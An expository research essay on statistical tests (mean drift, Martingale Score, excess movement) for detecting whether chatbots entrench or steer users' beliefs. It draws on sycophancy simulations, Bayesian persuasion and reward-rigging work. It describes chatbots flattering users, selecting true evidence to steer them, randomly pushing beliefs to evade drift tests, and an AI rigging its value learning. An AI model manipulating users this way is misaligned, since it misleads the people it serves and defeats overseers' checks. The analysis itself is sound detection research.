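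The factor $1 - 2b_t$ is positive when the belief is below 50% and negative when it is above, so excess movement is positive when beliefs tend to move toward 50% and negative when they tend to move away. It is twice the value of the target test with a target of 50%. Augenblick and Rabin like it partly because this target is fixed. Unlike autocorrelation, it doesn't require the researcher to guess how long a reversal takes. They also report the ratio of movement to the reduction in uncertainty, which should be 1. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the person's growing certainty justifies.

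The changes are squared because a Bayesian whose belief takes very many tiny steps could accumulate an arbitrarily large total if movement were the sum of the plain distances. An alternative is to use Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, with a matching measure of movement. This gives more weight to beliefs near certainty.

The test also needs probabilities. If a user's estimate of next year's profit repeatedly moves between $10,000 and $90,000, we can't tell whether that is excessive without knowing how wide a range of profits the user thinks possible. Augenblick and Rabin show that without such information, any sequence of estimates could be likely for some Bayesian. A probability for a yes-or-no claim gives this information because it determines the uncertainty. For a question with several possible answers, researchers add up the squared changes over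 all the answers and measure uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* uses this method alongside the Martingale Score and corrects both for noise in the measured beliefs.

### Three small datasets

Suppose half of the users in a study start at 0.3 and half at 0.7. The figures below are each half's average final belief. Individual users may scatter around these averages without affecting any of the three statistics, because each statistic depends only on the average change at each prior. Extra scatter increases movement and the reduction in uncertainty by the same amount.

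| | Users at 0.3 go to | Users at 0.7 go to | Mean drift | Martingale Score | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.02 |
| Steering | 0.35 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Overreaction | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.02 |

With a sycophantic chatbot, belief falls by 0.05 among the doubters, who start at 0.3, and rises by 0.05 among the believers, who start at 0.7, so the mean drift is zero. The two changes differ by 0.10 and the priors differ by 0.40, so the slope is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The excess movement is 0.4 × −0.05 = −0.02 for the doubters and −0.4 × 0.05 = −0.02 for the believers. The positive slope and the negative excess movement both indicate entrenchment.

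Steering raises every user's belief by five percentage points. The Martingale Score does not detect this shift, because beliefs change by the same amount at every prior. Excess movement is +0.02 for the users whom the chatbot pushed toward 0.5 and −0.02 for those whom it pushed away, so it averages zero and also misses the shift. Of these three measures, only mean drift detects it.

Overreaction has the opposite signs to sycophancy. Whatever users believed at the start of the study, their beliefs were too extreme, and on average they then become less extreme.

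These clean results depend on priors spread evenly around 0.5. For a single step, the three statistics obey the equation

$$\text{excess movement} = (1 - 2\bar b) \times \text{drift} \;-\; 2 \times \text{slope} \times \text{variance of priors}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average prior. If the steered users had started at 0.6 and 0.8 instead, and had again gained five points each, the excess movement would have been −0.4 × 0.05 = −0.02, exactly as with sycophancy. If they had started at 0.2 and 0.4, it would have been +0.02, as with overreaction. So when *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* treats negative excess movement as entrenchment and positive as overreaction, this is safe only if the drift is small or the slope agrees.

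The slope can mislead in a similar way. Suppose users at 0.6 fall to 0.5 and users at 0.8 fall to 0.75. The Martingale Score is 0.05/0.20 = +0.25, the same as in the sycophancy data, even though everyone has become less sure of the side they favoured. The shop's chatbot, which moved customers a tenth of the way to 90%, would score −0.1, which looks like overreaction even though the chatbot is steering them.

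The remedy is to test the regression's intercept, $\beta_0$, together with its slope. He et al. show in their proof that the martingale property makes both zero, but their score uses only the slope. The intercept is easiest to interpret after subtracting 0.5 from every prior, because it then equals the belief change that the regression predicts for an undecided user. This intercept is 0 in the sycophancy and overreaction data and +0.05 in the steering data. A joint test of whether the intercept and slope are both zero would detect all three patterns.

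It would still not detect everything. Suppose equal numbers of users start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and finish on average at 0.25, 0.4 and 0.85. An observer can predict the change in every group. But the drift, slope, intercept and excess movement are all zero, because a straight line can't fit average changes that are positive, then negative, then positive again. With enough users, a researcher could test the average change separately at each level of prior belief.

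The wording of the claims also affects some of these measures. Suppose the two halves of the sycophancy data concern different claims, and the researcher negates one of them. All the users now start at 0.3 and fall to 0.25. The mean drift changes from 0 to −0.05, and the slope is undefined because the priors don't vary. The excess movement is still −0.02, because negating a claim reverses the sign of both factors in the product. Excess movement is therefore useful for pooling conversations about unrelated subjects.

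### What might lie behind each pattern

None of the three patterns requires a manipulative chatbot. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* traces them all to incomplete trust in an honest source and works out when each one arises. In its main example, a student gets feedback from an adviser who has truthfully explained how often good and mediocre work earn praise, but the student gives some weight to a different theory of how the adviser judges work. If the adviser is more lenient than that theory implies, praise comes more often than the student expects, and the student drifts toward thinking the work is good. If the adviser is more accurate than the theory implies, strong opinions grow stronger, as in the sycophancy data; if the adviser is less accurate, they weaken, as with overreaction. The strength of the student's doubt changes the size of the effect but not its form, as long as the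 doubt doesn't make anyone update in the wrong direction.

Ordinary mistakes in weighing evidence also produce these signs. Take someone who is 20% confident in a claim and about to receive a signal that points to the truth four times out of five. A Bayesian would go to 50% after a favourable signal and to about 6% after an unfavourable one. The favourable signal has a 32% chance of arriving, and the average comes to 20%. Augenblick and Rabin describe four biases that break this balance:

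- Someone who gives the signal double weight goes to 80% or 1.5%, for an average of about 27%.
- Someone who gives it half weight goes to 33% or 11%, for an average of about 18%.
- Someone who gives their prior half weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, goes to 67% or 11%, for an average of about 29%.
- Someone who gives their prior double weight, a form of confirmation bias, stays at 20% or goes to 1.5%, for an average of about 7%.

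Averages above 20% are closer to 50%, so overweighting the signal and neglecting the prior both produce positive excess movement, while the other two biases produce negative excess movement. This complicates tests for sycophancy, because a stubborn user who underweights honest replies will also seem to be entrenching.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests by simulating people with mild versions of these biases, who received a long run of signals that each pointed to the truth 75% of the time. With 100 trajectories per sample, excess movement detected underweighted signals in 63% of samples, overweighted signals in 62%, base-rate neglect in 70% and confirmation bias in nearly all. The robust autocorrelation test detected them in 14%, 14%, 24% and 87%. Mean drift detected each bias in at most 10% of samples, because the simulated people did not favour either side. But when simulated people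 without these biases started with a prior of 60% for something with a 50% chance, mean drift detected the error in 52% of samples and the other two tests in only 6%, barely above the 5% expected by chance. Steering also moves people toward one side, so excess movement would probably detect it poorly.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting

In the same paper, Augenblick and Rabin measure excess movement in three real datasets. In the first, 3,408 volunteers gave nearly 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers encouraged them to update often, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Augenblick and Rabin found that measurement error would have to be implausibly large to explain this excess.

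Excess movement also seems to be a trait of the individual forecaster. Forecasters who had a lot of it in the first half of a year tended to have a lot in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who gave more forecasts than average. As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to manipulate these people. So if chatbot users showed 20% excess movement, that alone would be no reason to suspect the chatbot. A researcher would have to compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

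The second set came from a computer program on the website FanGraphs, which estimates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play from how often teams won from similar positions in the past. When Kevin Kouzmanoff of the San Diego Padres tied a game with a home run in 2008, his team's chance went from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over 11,753 games, the estimates moved about 7% less than the reduction in uncertainty. One possible cause is that baseball had changed. If teams leading 3–1 in the ninth inning used to win 90% of the time but now always win, the program will still give them 90%, and its estimate will always rise to 100% at the end.

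Augenblick and Rabin still regard the program as well calibrated, which is consistent because calibration compares single forecasts with outcomes and ignores how forecasts change over time. Suppose someone starts at 50%, receives signals that are right 75% of the time, and remembers only the latest one. Their 75% forecasts come true 75% of the time. But their estimates keep swinging between 25% and 75%, and an observer who sees them at 75% can expect their next estimate to be lower on average.

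For the third set, Augenblick and Rabin treated prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, as one person's beliefs. Across more than 7 million transactions on 286,257 sporting events, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 4.6%. Once they removed the smallest bets, the gap shrank to 1.2%. With that much data, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than the significance test.

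### Blind spots

Betfair prices moved too much early in games and too little near the end, and these errors offset each other to produce the near-balance. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. They overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were.

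Betting and stock-option prices followed the same pattern, moving too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little as the outcome approached. Augenblick and colleagues found this by comparing movement with uncertainty reduction at each distance from the outcome, rather than relying on one overall average. A similar breakdown might be worthwhile for chatbot conversations, because if users make too much of vague encouragement and too little of solid evidence, a long conversation containing both could pass the overall test.

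Excess movement also fails to detect any change that starts at exactly 50%, however large or predictable, because $1 - 2b_t$ is zero there. The user with the business idea started at 50%, and an observer who had read the chatbot's instructions expected them to finish at 73%. The movement is 0.227² ≈ 0.052, and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.25 − 0.727 × 0.273 ≈ 0.052, so the excess is zero. The Martingale Score doesn't help if all the users start at 50%, because their priors don't vary. Researchers therefore need the mean drift for undecided users, who are the people most likely to ask for advice.

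All of these statistics are also zero for beliefs that are coherent but rest on the wrong source. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who reports sensible beliefs about signals from a completely different process will pass their test. Suppose the amateur mathematician asks a chatbot to run the computer check, but the chatbot makes up the result instead, reporting success 90% of the time and failure 10% of the time. The mathematician's confidence rises to 84.4% or falls to 40%, just as it would after a real check, and still averages 80%.

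Revealing whether the formula is right as a final step would expose this. The formula has an 80% chance of being right whichever result the chatbot made up, so mathematicians who heard of a failure would on average rise from 40% to 80% confidence when they learned the answer. But this requires somebody to know the answer.

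## What traces do sycophancy and steering leave in a user's beliefs?

A sycophantic chatbot can leave a positive, zero or even negative Martingale Score, depending on how it chooses its replies and what users assume about that choice. Chandra and colleagues specify both in a simulation, so we can work out the traces reply by reply.

### A conversation in four steps

The simulated user is unsure about a claim H, for example that vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

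1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time, and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence, such as today's headlines about a vaccine study and about a child's reaction to a flu shot. It does not know whether H is true.
3. The chatbot tells the user about one of them. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it says whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced, whether or not it is true.
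4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Each piece of evidence is weak, pointing toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. In each round, the chatbot is sycophantic with probability π. Chandra and colleagues started every user at 50% confidence in H and made H true in every run. For each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that H was false.

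A naive user treats every reply as impartial, so each one multiplies or divides their odds by 1.5. Twelve more replies on one side than on the other are enough to raise their belief from 50% to over 99%. Naive users almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot. They spiralled significantly more often at a sycophancy rate of π = 0.1, and half of them did at π = 1. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues, who measured rates between 50% and 70%.

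At π = 1 the replies contain no information about H, so users are equally likely to end up sure of either side. The first opinion a user voices raises their confidence in that side to 60%, and from there they end up certain of it about 74% of the time. Chandra and colleagues say that the outcome depends on this first opinion, which slightly overstates its effect because the user picks a new opinion each round.

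Sycophancy caused more spirals than false statements alone. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the flattering one did at every value of π above zero.

They then allowed the sycophantic chatbot to report only true evidence. Naive users spiralled less often, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. The chatbot can still reinforce a false belief because it chooses between two pieces of evidence. When H is true, the chance that at least one of them points against H is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. A user who wrongly doubts H will therefore hear true evidence for their doubts 64% of the time from a fully sycophantic chatbot, compared with 40% from an impartial one.

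### The slope that sycophancy leaves

Take a naive user who is 70% confident in H. A reply that supports H moves them to 77.8%, and a reply that opposes it moves them to 60.9%. The user thinks a supporting reply has probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so they expect to stay where they are:

$$0.54 \times 0.778 + 0.46 \times 0.609 = 0.70$$

A fully sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user says, and this user says H 70% of the time. Their average belief after the reply is actually

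$$0.7 \times 0.778 + 0.3 \times 0.609 = 0.727$$

The user drifts upward by 2.7 points. By symmetry, a user at 30% drifts downward by 2.7 points, and a user at 50% doesn't drift at all. In general, if $b$ is the user's belief and $b_+$ and $b_-$ are their beliefs after a supporting and an opposing reply, the expected change is

$$[\,b - (0.4 + 0.2b)\,]\,(b_+ - b_-) = 0.8\,(b - 0.5)\,(b_+ - b_-)$$

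The first bracket is the actual probability of a supporting reply minus the probability that the user assumes. It is positive for priors above 50% and negative for priors below. Sycophancy therefore produces a positive slope, with no mean drift when priors are spread evenly around 50%. If the chatbot is sycophantic only some of the time, the expected change shrinks in proportion to π, provided users' priors are calibrated.

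The table shows the same calculation for other chatbots, giving a naive user's average belief after one reply, assuming calibrated priors. The last two columns assume that half the users start at 30% and half at 70%.

| Chatbot | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | Mean drift | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 30.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophantic, free to invent | 27.3% | 50.0% | 72.7% | 0 | +0.14 |
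| Sycophantic, true evidence only | 28.4% | 50.0% | 71.6% | 0 | +0.08 |
| Random inventions | 30.7% | 50.0% | 69.3% | 0 | −0.03 |
| Steering toward H, true evidence only | 34.1% | 54.8% | 74.1% | +0.04 | 0 |

Random inventions leave a negative slope because they oppose the user's view more often than the user expects from real evidence. Sycophancy can also lead users to false certainty, but it leaves a positive slope.

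These slopes are for a single reply, and the effect of sycophancy compounds over a conversation. In a long conversation with a fully sycophantic chatbot, a user who starts out 69% confident in H ends up certain of H about 90% of the time, rather than the 69% implied by the martingale property. If half of the users started at 31% and half at 69%, the Martingale Score for the whole conversation would be about 1.1, roughly eight times the score for one reply.

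The slope also depends on how people choose what to say. A user at 70% who always voices the side they favour moves to 77.8% every time, and the score for one reply rises to 0.39. Real users probably fall between this behaviour and the random choice in the simulation.

A researcher who studied only people who were already convinced could get a Martingale Score with the wrong sign. The drift is largest when a user's belief is around 80%, at 3.1 points per reply, and falls to 1.4 points at 95% because there is little room left to move. A sample split between users at 80% and users at 95% would therefore have a score of −0.11, which looks like overreaction. Excess movement would still be negative, correctly indicating entrenchment.

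The average trajectory in Chandra and colleagues' runs can't serve as a test, because H is true in all of them. Honest learning alone moves the average, as it did for the thousand users who asked about one false rumour. Here, one reply from an impartial chatbot moves it from 50% to 52%. Adding an equal number of runs in which H is false would cancel this shift.

### Steering with true facts

A chatbot that steers ignores what the user says. The last row of the table describes one that looks at both pieces of evidence and reports one that favours H whenever it can. It reports evidence for H 84% of the time if H is true and 64% if H is false, in both cases 24 percentage points more often than an impartial chatbot would. Naive users who start at 30% and at 70% therefore both gain four points, so the mean drift is four points and the slope is zero.

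*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) applies the same idea to a simulated scientific community. A propagandist passes policy makers only the scientists' results that favour one theory, while the policy makers also hear directly from some of the scientists. The propagandist invents nothing and doesn't interfere with the research. For a wide range of settings, the policy makers' beliefs were highly accurate without the propagandist but as inaccurate as possible with one. The paper argues that the tobacco industry used very similar strategies to influence the public.

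The policy makers go wrong because they treat selected results as a fair sample. A chatbot user who knew about the selection could use Demski's method for clever arguers. In the example above, someone at 70% who knows that the chatbot favours H should go up only to 75.4% on hearing evidence for H. If the chatbot reports evidence against H, it must have had nothing more favourable to report, so they should fall to 50.9%. The chance of hearing evidence for H is 78%, so the user's expected belief is again 70%.

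### The gap between actual and assumed behaviour

When the same suspicious user talks to an impartial chatbot, they give supporting evidence less weight than it deserves and treat opposing evidence as an admission. Supporting evidence arrives only 54% of the time, so their average belief falls from 70% to 64.1%. This drift is larger than the one steering causes in a naive user, even though the chatbot is honest.

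When users are Bayesian and have calibrated priors, the test detects differences between how an AI behaves and how its users think it behaves. A biased AI passes if its users correctly allow for the bias, and an honest AI can fail if they suspect it of a bias it doesn't have.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach a similar result with a model they built to explain an experiment on AI advice. Two users disagree about a quantity, such as next year's return on the stock market. The AI has its own estimate and shades it by an amount β toward whichever side each user favours. The users don't know β, but they expect it to be $\bar\beta$ on average and subtract that from the advice. If Δμ is the initial gap between the two users and $w$ is the weight they give to advice, the gap changes by

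$$w\,[\,2(\beta - \bar\beta) - \Delta\mu\,]$$

Sycophancy matters only to the extent that it differs from what users expect. If they expect the right amount, it drops out of the formula, though uncertainty about β still makes them give all advice less weight. If they naively expect too little, the advice brings their beliefs together less than it should.

The term −Δμ can hide sycophancy in the Martingale Score. Two users who disagree about a question can't both be right, and honest advice pulls both toward the same estimate. Suppose one user expects a return of +10%, the other expects −10%, and both give the advice a weight of one half. Honest advice narrows the 20-point gap by 10 points, for a score of −0.5. If the AI's advice leans four points further toward each user's view than that user expects, the gap still narrows by 6 points, for a score of −0.3. The score is negative even though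 the users have underestimated the AI's sycophancy. A researcher could detect the sycophancy only by comparing this score with the score for an honest AI's advice on the same question.

Users can also create the gap knowingly. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* describes researchers who adopt an assumption they don't believe because they can't interpret their data without it. Unlike someone who sincerely holds a wrong model, such a researcher expects their own beliefs to violate the martingale property. A chatbot user who can't check any sources might likewise decide to treat the replies as true for now, and could predict how their beliefs will shift as a result.

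### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated informed users, who know exactly how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gives one. These users start by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revise their estimates of π and H together after each reply.

Informed users spiralled far less often than naive ones, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from π = 0.6 upward because such constant agreement made the chatbot's sycophancy apparent. When the chatbot could report only true evidence, the rate rose with π and was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 upward. Informed users were harmed more by selected true evidence than by invented evidence, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection is harder to notice.

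The first reply shows what happens to the drift. An informed user at 70% who says H and hears agreement rises to only 72.7%, compared with 77.8% for a naive user, because the chatbot might have agreed anyway. If it disagrees, they fall to 60.9%, just as a naive user would, because in this model only an impartial reply ever contradicts the user. Their average belief after one reply then depends on the real value of π:

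- If the chatbot is fully sycophantic (π = 1), it is 71.0%.
- If π = 0.5, which is what the user expects on average, it is exactly 70%.
- If the chatbot is impartial (π = 0), it is 69.0%.

So an informed user shows entrenchment with a very sycophantic chatbot, though less than half as much as a naive user does, and what looks like overreaction with an honest chatbot. These drifts cancel, both on the first reply and over the whole conversation, if informed users have calibrated priors about H and π varies across chatbots as they expect.

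With a very sycophantic chatbot, even the small initial drift doesn't last. As the chatbot keeps agreeing, the user concludes that its replies are worthless as evidence and stops reacting to them. Chandra and colleagues found that the average informed user of such a chatbot learned little about H and stayed close to 50% confidence in it. A researcher who began measuring late in the conversation would find almost no movement and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was impartial.

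Carlsmith's limit on large rises in confidence also applies to informed users, if their beliefs about the chatbots are right on average. They have at most a 50/99 chance of ever going from 50% to 99% confidence that H is false, and at most 1% of those who reach 99% will be wrong. So when H is true, at most about 1% of informed users will ever become 99% sure that it is false, averaged over the values of π they consider possible. The rate can be higher for particular values of π. Chandra and colleagues, who compare the result to Bayesian persuasion, point out that even 0.1% of a billion users would be a million people.

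### Sycophancy that leaves a different trace

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths model a sycophant that leaves no slope. It produces evidence as if the user's stated opinion were true, so its replies don't always support that opinion. With Chandra and colleagues' numbers, if a user who is 70% confident in H says H, the chatbot supports H 60% of the time. If the user says the opposite, it supports H 40% of the time. The overall chance of a reply supporting H is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is what a naive user expects.

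Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief stays at the prior however many hypotheses there are, as long as users choose which opinion to voice in proportion to their beliefs. But each user who keeps voicing the same hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it. Out of a hundred users who start out 70% confident in H, about 70 will end up sure of H and 30 sure of the opposite. Although none of them will have learned anything, this is the same split as if they had all learned the truth about claims that are true 70% of the time.

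A researcher can detect this kind of sycophancy from the transcript, which records what the user said. With an impartial chatbot, a user who has just voiced H should still expect no change in belief. With Batista and Griffiths' sycophant, a user at 70% who voices H gains 1.0 point on average, and one who voices the opposite loses 2.4 points. These changes cancel out when the two groups are pooled. With the always-agreeing chatbot, the gain is 7.8 points and the loss is 9.1, so there too the voiced opinion predicts the change much better than the prior does. The voiced opinion is predictive even for users at exactly 50%, where the slope and excess movement fail. However, this test assumes that the stated probability captures everything the user knows. If people voice H when they have good reasons that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, honest evidence will also tend to support H.

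Sycophancy can also make people change their minds too little. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the AI's own best estimate is. They study a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised. Bold answers suggest precise information, so if users check every answer equally often, the company does best by having the model exaggerate. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by having the model move some answers toward what users already believe.

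Suppose a homeowner expects a renovation to cost $50,000. The AI's best estimate is $70,000, but it says $60,000. If the homeowner accepts this, later evidence will raise their estimate by another $10,000 on average. Their revisions will then be positively autocorrelated, as in the forecasts that Nordhaus studied. Exaggerated answers would leave the opposite trace, with later evidence tending to reverse the first revision.

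### When the user pulls back

Real users may not be Bayesian, and their own habits can hide the effect of a chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model belief as a quantity $x$, the logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50%. For a user with no initial bias and no outside evidence, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x - 2r \sinh x$$

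The term $ax$ is the push from sycophancy. Its strength $a$ is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The other term pulls the user's belief back toward 50% and grows rapidly as the user approaches certainty.

When $a$ is less than $2r$, the pull returns every belief to 50%. Above that threshold, 50% becomes unstable and beliefs settle at one of two levels, one below 50% and one above. With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, these levels are about 10% and 90%. In Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, a naive user with a fully sycophantic chatbot keeps moving toward certainty.

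Ghosh and colleagues describe the user below the threshold as a rational Bayesian. But a belief that reliably fades toward 50% violates the martingale property, even with no chatbot involved. Such a user would have a negative Martingale Score, and mild sycophancy would only bring the score closer to zero. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the sycophantic chatbot makes people more rational.

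Chandra and colleagues' model also has thresholds, although its users are Bayesian. If H is true and π is above 1/6, a naive user who is nearly certain that H is false will on average become even more certain. The threshold rises to 5/12 if the chatbot can report only true evidence. Below these thresholds, users can still spiral through a run of bad luck, but later evidence tends to correct them.

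The two models differ on remedies. Ghosh and colleagues model selective truth-telling as adding to the effect of flattery, so it deepens the trap, whereas in Chandra and colleagues' model, forbidding the sycophant to make things up weakens it. Ghosh and colleagues also define an informed user as one with almost no fondness for flattery. This assumption removes the feedback, and so rules out the possibility that someone who understands sycophancy could still be misled by it.

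To detect sycophancy, Ghosh and colleagues propose starting many separate conversations from a state of confusion, leaning slightly in a different direction each time. If the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence depending on the lean, it may be sycophantic. Comparing the chatbot's replies directly avoids the problem of the user's own habits.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, try instead to catch spirals as they happen. They adapted Chandra and colleagues' simulation to 50-round conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic 90% of the time. The user became more than 90% confident in the claim in 53.6% of 1,000 runs, but the average final belief was only 0.54, so mean drift would have given little sign of the problem.

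Their warning signal is a rapid fall in the user's uncertainty (entropy) while confidence in the claim rises. But honest evidence also reduces uncertainty on average, so the signal can't be used to distinguish a spiral from ordinary learning. When the signal appears, their system pulls the user's belief partway back toward 50%, whether or not the belief is correct. This cut the share of spirals to 16.6%, and a version that can also restore an earlier belief cut it to 9.0%.

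The average final belief fell from 0.54 to 0.40 with the first system and to 0.32 with the second. The warning signal requires confidence in the claim to be rising, so the system interrupts movement toward the claim but not away from it. Steering would produce this kind of one-sided shift in the average, although Beaumaster and Schrater take the figure of 0.32 as a sign that users are still learning.

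## Can an AI manipulate without causing predictable drift?

An AI can manipulate users without causing predictable drift. It can give them honest information designed to change what they do, push their beliefs in random directions, or influence something that nobody measures. All three can leave the average belief unchanged.

### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not. Both start out 30% confident that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts only if her confidence reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report whatever he finds. The judge knows what he chose and why.

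Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, so the judge's confidence in guilt rises to exactly 50% and she convicts. In the other 40% of cases, the investigation proves innocence and her confidence falls to zero. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows 70% are innocent. Her average confidence is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before the investigation. Excess movement is also zero, since the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.06.

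The judge's average posterior would be 30% under any investigation, because she knows how likely each finding is and updates by Bayes' rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the converse, that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation would produce it. The prosecutor can therefore choose whatever spread of beliefs suits him, as long as the average stays at 30%. He gains because the verdict depends only on whether the judge's confidence in guilt reaches 50%. He loses nothing when it falls to zero, since she would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

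A shop's chatbot could sell extended warranties in the same way. Suppose the warranty is worth buying for 30% of customers, and customers buy it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be worth it for them. The chatbot offers a quiz that recommends the warranty to everyone who would benefit and to 3/7 of those who wouldn't. If customers know from reviews that only half of these recommendations are right, 60% of them buy the warranty, and the average belief across all customers stays at 30%. If they think the quiz is infallible, the average rises to 60%, and a researcher would see the drift. So this kind of persuasion escapes the test only when users correctly understand how the AI chooses what to tell them.

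Language models can learn strategies like the prosecutor's. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models play the prosecutor and the judge with the same 30% prior, but the prosecutor selected from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. An algorithm repeatedly improved both models' prompts. The prosecutor learned to describe guilty defendants accurately and some innocent ones as guilty, much like the theoretically optimal strategy. When the judge could remember earlier rounds, it retaliated against too much deception, and the prosecutor settled on a fairly low rate of lying. Li and colleagues measured how often the prosecutor lied, so their results show that models can find the strategy, but not that the judge's beliefs had zero drift.

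### Is this manipulation?

Kamenica and Gentzkow write that the prosecutor chooses information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit." But most definitions of manipulation that philosophers and AI researchers use would not cover what he does. He hides nothing from the judge and doesn't trick or pressure her. His method also depends on her reasoning well, so it doesn't bypass or weaken her reason.

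It doesn't harm her either. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. This fits Good's theorem, by which free information can't make her expect to do worse. But she gains nothing, although a more informative investigation could have made her right every time. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this kind of persuasion puts the receiver at a disadvantage, and that the outcome need not be good for society. In the courtroom, it harms the innocent defendants who go to prison, who make up 30% of all defendants.

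The case for calling it manipulation is stronger if users don't know the system's purpose. The shop's customers might have learned from experience how often the quiz is right without realising that the shop tuned it to sell as many warranties as possible. If manipulation is hidden influence, as one account holds, the shop is manipulating them even though their beliefs don't drift predictably.

### Pushing users at random

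Suppose a brokerage earns commission whether its customers buy or sell a share. Customers who think the share is equally likely to rise or fall don't trade, so the brokerage wants them to be more certain in either direction. Its chatbot tosses a coin for each customer. On heads it persuades the customer to be 90% confident that the share will rise, and on tails only 10% confident.

Average confidence stays at 50%. Excess movement is zero, as it is for any single change that starts at 50%. An honest analyst who was right 90% of the time would have produced the same beliefs. But the chatbot's customers are right only half the time when they are 90% confident. Their average squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.41, whereas the analyst would have cut it to 0.09.

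The trick also works on customers who start with an opinion, if the chatbot weights the coin. If a customer's belief starts at 70%, the chatbot could raise it to 90% three times out of four and lower it to 10% otherwise.

Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, raised this problem for AIs that learn what people value. Suppose an AI thinks that two goals are equally likely to be the right one, and plans to find out by asking people. Conservation of expected ethics requires that the AI's expected future estimate also be fifty-fifty. Armstrong lists five things the AI could do without breaking this rule:

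- not ask
- ask casually
- ask emphatically
- build a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other
- build a robot that works out how people are going to answer, then rewires them to answer the opposite way

The last option conserves the average only because both answers are equally likely. If there were a 70% chance that people would choose the first goal, reversing their answers would lower the expected estimate to 30%. The brokerage's chatbot could use the same method by working out what good evidence would lead each customer to believe and arguing for the opposite. If the evidence favoured a rise for half of them, the average estimate would again stay at 50%, but customers who became 90% confident of a rise would be right only 10% of the time.

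### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, propose two stronger conditions. They consider an AI that must learn its reward function, the rule that scores how well it is doing, while it is already acting. They call the learning process *unriggable* if the AI can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, on average, by acting differently. Let h be a complete history of the AI's actions and observations, π a policy for choosing actions, and e(h) the average of the reward functions that the AI considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. Then

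$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy π, and this must hold from every point in the history onward. The AI's estimates then form a martingale whatever it does. A test on recorded conversations checks only the policy that the AI actually followed.

The stronger condition is *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the AI's actions can't change. The AI can therefore discover its reward function but can't influence it.

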